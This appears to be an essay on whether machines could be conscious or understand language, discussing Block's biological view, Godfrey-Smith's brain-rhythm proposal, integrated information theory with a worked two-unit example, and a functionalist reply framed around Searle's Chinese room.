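Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, adds that there may have been few workable alternatives to combining electrical and chemical signaling in brains. Neurons with only electrical connections might be very fast but hard for experience to rewire. A brain that only broadcast chemicals, without targeted connections, might work well in a simple animal that didn't need to act quickly. Combining the two gives speed and flexibility. This explains well why brains work as they do, but Godfrey-Smith doesn't see how it helps to explain why they feel anything.

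The blog post makes the same complaint, and attributes it to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau as well. It also raises a problem for the distinction between roles and realizers. A chemical that realizes the role of passing on a signal also has a more detailed role, such as fitting a receptor and opening an ion channel. Something else could perhaps play that role too. On this view, Block and the functionalists disagree only about how detailed a description must be to include everything that matters.

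It is hard to think of an experiment that would support Block's view. If surgeons replaced the chemical junctions in the waitress's brain with electrical ones that had the same effects, she would say she felt fine, just as she did with the chips. Block points out that theories that tie consciousness to computation tend to favour consciousness in AI over consciousness in insects, and that theories that tie it to the underlying mechanisms may do the reverse. But we could use this difference to test the theories only if we already knew whether insects were conscious.

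Block separates consciousness from much of what goes into understanding. He told Carroll there is a good case that a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning really is reasoning. He thinks consciousness may be more like freezing, because a computer can do the computations for freezing without making ice. So Block's suggestion could be right even if a silicon machine really did reason that the man in Searle's story didn't eat his hamburger.

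### Rhythms in the brain

Godfrey-Smith's own candidate is the brain's electrical rhythms, which are slower and more diffuse than the firing of individual neurons and can span large parts of the brain. Doctors record them from outside the skull with an EEG. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, Godfrey-Smith (2026) explains that these rhythms consist of charged particles moving back and forth across cell membranes, often too weakly to make a neuron fire, and aren't just the combined firing of many neurons. The rhythms affect when neurons fire, and the firing affects the rhythms.

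The rhythms change when people fall asleep, concentrate or go under anaesthetic. Something similar happens in flies, bees and octopuses. In one experiment, Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. The researchers could detect the flicker in the flies' brain activity and so tell which object a fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger one. But after the researchers used a reward circuit in a fly's brain to make the small one more attractive, the fly was more likely to attend to it. A faster rhythm in its brain then synchronised with the small object's flicker.

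Godfrey-Smith also thinks the rhythms fit what experience is like. While the waitress attends to an order, her mood, her tired feet and the noise from the kitchen also affect how things feel to her. He suggests this is easier to explain if her experience depends on large patterns of activity that many things can alter at once.

One objection is that the rhythms are a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. The hum may also change with what the computer is doing, but we don't need it to explain the computer's results. The fly experiment can't rule this out because the researchers changed what the flies attended to, not the rhythms. Godfrey-Smith has better evidence from people, who did better on memory tasks when researchers used a device on the scalp to make one slow rhythm more synchronised.

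Block has put another objection to Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights and similar sources constantly expose our brains to flicker at various rates, which might disturb their rhythms. If these rhythms mattered so much to consciousness, we would expect to notice more of an effect. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question but didn't answer it.

A programmer could make a computer calculate the rhythms, but the computer wouldn't have them. Godfrey-Smith thinks a machine that had them would need new hardware, with something like cell membranes in its parts. The machine might not need to be fully alive, so his view is more open to conscious machines than Seth's is.

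He is mainly concerned with feeling, and thinks that a nervous system may make only a fine-grained difference to intelligence. But his best evidence that the rhythms do anything comes from memory tasks, and people use memory to understand stories. If the rhythms help a reader remember that the hamburger was burnt, they contribute to understanding, but a computer can remember it without them.

### A measure of causal power

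The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory defines "causal power" mathematically and identifies consciousness with a certain structure of causes and effects in a physical system, which need not be biological. Roughly, the parts of the system must affect one another so that the whole constrains its own past and future states more than the parts do separately.

A simplified version of the full calculation has two units, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0). At every step, each unit takes on the state the other had. If A is on and B is off, written as 10, the next state is 01.

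If the pair is in state 01, the state before it must have been 10. The present state therefore gives us two bits of information about the past, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to pick out one of the four possible states (00, 01, 10 and 11).

If we cut the connection from A to B, B goes on or off at random. When we then find the pair in state 01, we can still tell that B was off before, because A copied it. But we can no longer infer A's previous state from B, so the pair could have been in 00 or 10. This leaves one of the two bits. Cutting the connection from B to A instead also loses one bit.

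The theory looks for the cut that makes the least difference. Here every cut costs at least one bit, so on this simplified measure the pair has one bit of integrated information. (The full theory also considers how the present state constrains the next one, and looks for the group of units with the highest value.)

If B copies A but A responds only to something outside the pair, B has no effect on A. Cutting the direction from B to A therefore loses nothing, and the pair's integrated information is zero. The same is true of any network, however large, whose signals only go forwards. Seth explains that, according to the theory, such a network has no consciousness, while one with the right kind of physical feedback has some, whatever it is made of.

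This is how a machine could match a brain's functions without its experience. To copy the original pair for three steps, an engineer could build four pairs in a row. The first holds the starting state, say 10, and passes it to the second with the units crossed over, so the second holds 01. The third then holds 10 and the fourth 01. Reading the pairs in order gives the same states as the original, but no pair passes anything backwards, so the integrated information is zero. With enough extra units, an engineer could in principle unroll a network as complicated as a brain in the same way, for a conversation of any length.

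Ordinary computers do contain feedback, but according to the theory, consciousness depends on how the circuits affect one another, not on the program. A chip that simulated the waitress's brain would therefore still have the causal structure of a chip. If the theory is right, Searle was right that no program is sufficient for consciousness, and Boden was right that metal and silicon might do as well as neurons if they were connected properly.

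Researchers can check whether the theory fits what we know about people. For example, they can send a magnetic pulse into someone's brain while she is awake and again during dreamless sleep, and compare how the effects spread. They can't calculate the exact value for a brain because there are too many ways to divide it into two parts. A system of 40 units can be divided in more than 500 billion ways, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

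The theory has the strange consequence that our pair of units, left to itself, would apparently have a tiny amount of experience. The unrolled brain is a more serious problem, because it would say everything the original said, including that it was awake and had a headache. Someone who believes the original because of what it says needs a reason not to believe the copy, and the only one available is the theory.

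The measure also has little to do with understanding. The pair has some integrated information but can't do anything useful. The unrolled brain of a Chinese speaker has none, yet it could take an order and explain why the customer was upset. It would fail to understand only if understanding had to be conscious.

### The functionalist answer

A functionalist can reply to all these proposals in the same way:

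1. A feature of the brain either makes a difference to what the brain does, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, then anything else that made the same difference would serve just as well, whatever its material.
3. If it doesn't, nobody could detect that it contributed anything to the mind, so we have no reason to think that it does.
4. So no such feature gives us a reason to think that only living brains can have minds.

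For example, if brain rhythms help distant neurons fire together, a chip could use a clock signal to keep its parts in step. If the rhythms do nothing, they are just a by-product, like a computer's hum. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes part of this argument. It points out that a simulated process may differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that consciousness requires biology.

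Which features matter depends largely on what counts as something the brain does. If only what the waitress says and carries counts, many of the processes in her brain make no difference, because other processes could have produced the same behaviour. If every movement of every ion counts, practically everything makes a difference, and only another brain could do exactly the same.

Godfrey-Smith argues that no copy in a different material is functionally perfect. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two signals might no longer coincide, and either would change what the system does. Such differences will add up as surgeons replace more neurons. So he thinks the neuron replacement argument starts from a false assumption, and that we have no reason to believe the patient's experience would stay the same.

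Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so even the original brain wouldn't do exactly the same thing twice. A chip therefore only has to stay within the range of what the neuron might have done. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change each time they work, so small differences will accumulate.

Godfrey-Smith is probably right about that, but accumulated differences needn't matter. If the waitress had gone to bed an hour earlier last Tuesday, her neurons would have fired differently ever since, and she would still be conscious. For his argument to work, the chips must leave out something more important than small differences in timing. The rhythms might be an example, but then his case depends on them alone.

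The second premise helps the case for strong AI less than it seems to. Even if another material could make the same difference as a living cell, a program might not be able to. If the brain's rhythms only keep time, a clock signal could replace them. But if their spread through the brain as a continuous electrical pattern also matters, a machine would need a pattern like that, which software on an ordinary computer could not supply.

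Godfrey-Smith would accept this conclusion. He says biological naturalism is not the view that two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, and differ in whether they are conscious. Seth also allows that the special properties of living matter might turn out to be finer-scale patterns of organisation, but says life would still matter if they were. Against them, the functionalist has mostly shown that a conscious machine is possible in principle, which neither denies.

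The third premise is the important one against integrated information theory, because the unrolled brain outwardly behaves just like the original. But a difference in experience could be real even if it didn't show in behaviour. Block gave Carroll a possible example. The cones that respond mainly to red light and those that respond mainly to green normally contain different pigments. Some colour-blind people have the first pigment in both kinds of cone, and others have the second. Someone who inherited both conditions would have the two pigments swapped. She could tell red from green and would use the words like everyone else. On certain assumptions about how the cones connect to the rest of the visual system, red things would look to her the way green things look to other people.

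Block says that, according to calculations, such people exist, though nobody can test the assumptions about their experience. If the assumptions are right, these people see colours differently from the rest of us, and neither we nor they have noticed. So it would be a mistake to infer that their experience is the same as ours just because nobody can detect a difference by talking to them.

Still, we take this possibility seriously because of what scientists know about ordinary colour vision. Supporters of integrated information theory would similarly need good evidence from ordinary people before asking us to believe that an unrolled brain feels nothing. But being awake differs from dreamless sleep in what the brain does as well as in how much information it integrates, so a functionalist theory could explain the same results. The third premise is therefore too strong as a general principle,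 but nobody yet has evidence for any of these features that a functionalist couldn't accept.

But functionalists can't tell whether a copy with the right functions is conscious either, except by trusting what it says and does. Block thinks the argument from neuron replacement begs the question because it treats unchanged behaviour as a sign of unchanged experience.

The functionalist answer is much stronger if understanding Chinese means being competent in it. A feature of the brain that makes no difference to what anybody can do with the language isn't part of that competence, and a program may be able to reproduce the effect of a feature that does make a difference.

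These features also don't explain how a word comes to be about something. The waitress would have the same kind of metabolism, chemical junctions and brain rhythms if she had grown up in Busan and never learnt the word 汉堡. So a critic of Boden who uses Seth's, Block's or Godfrey-Smith's work to argue that a silicon machine couldn't understand Chinese must also show that understanding has to be conscious.
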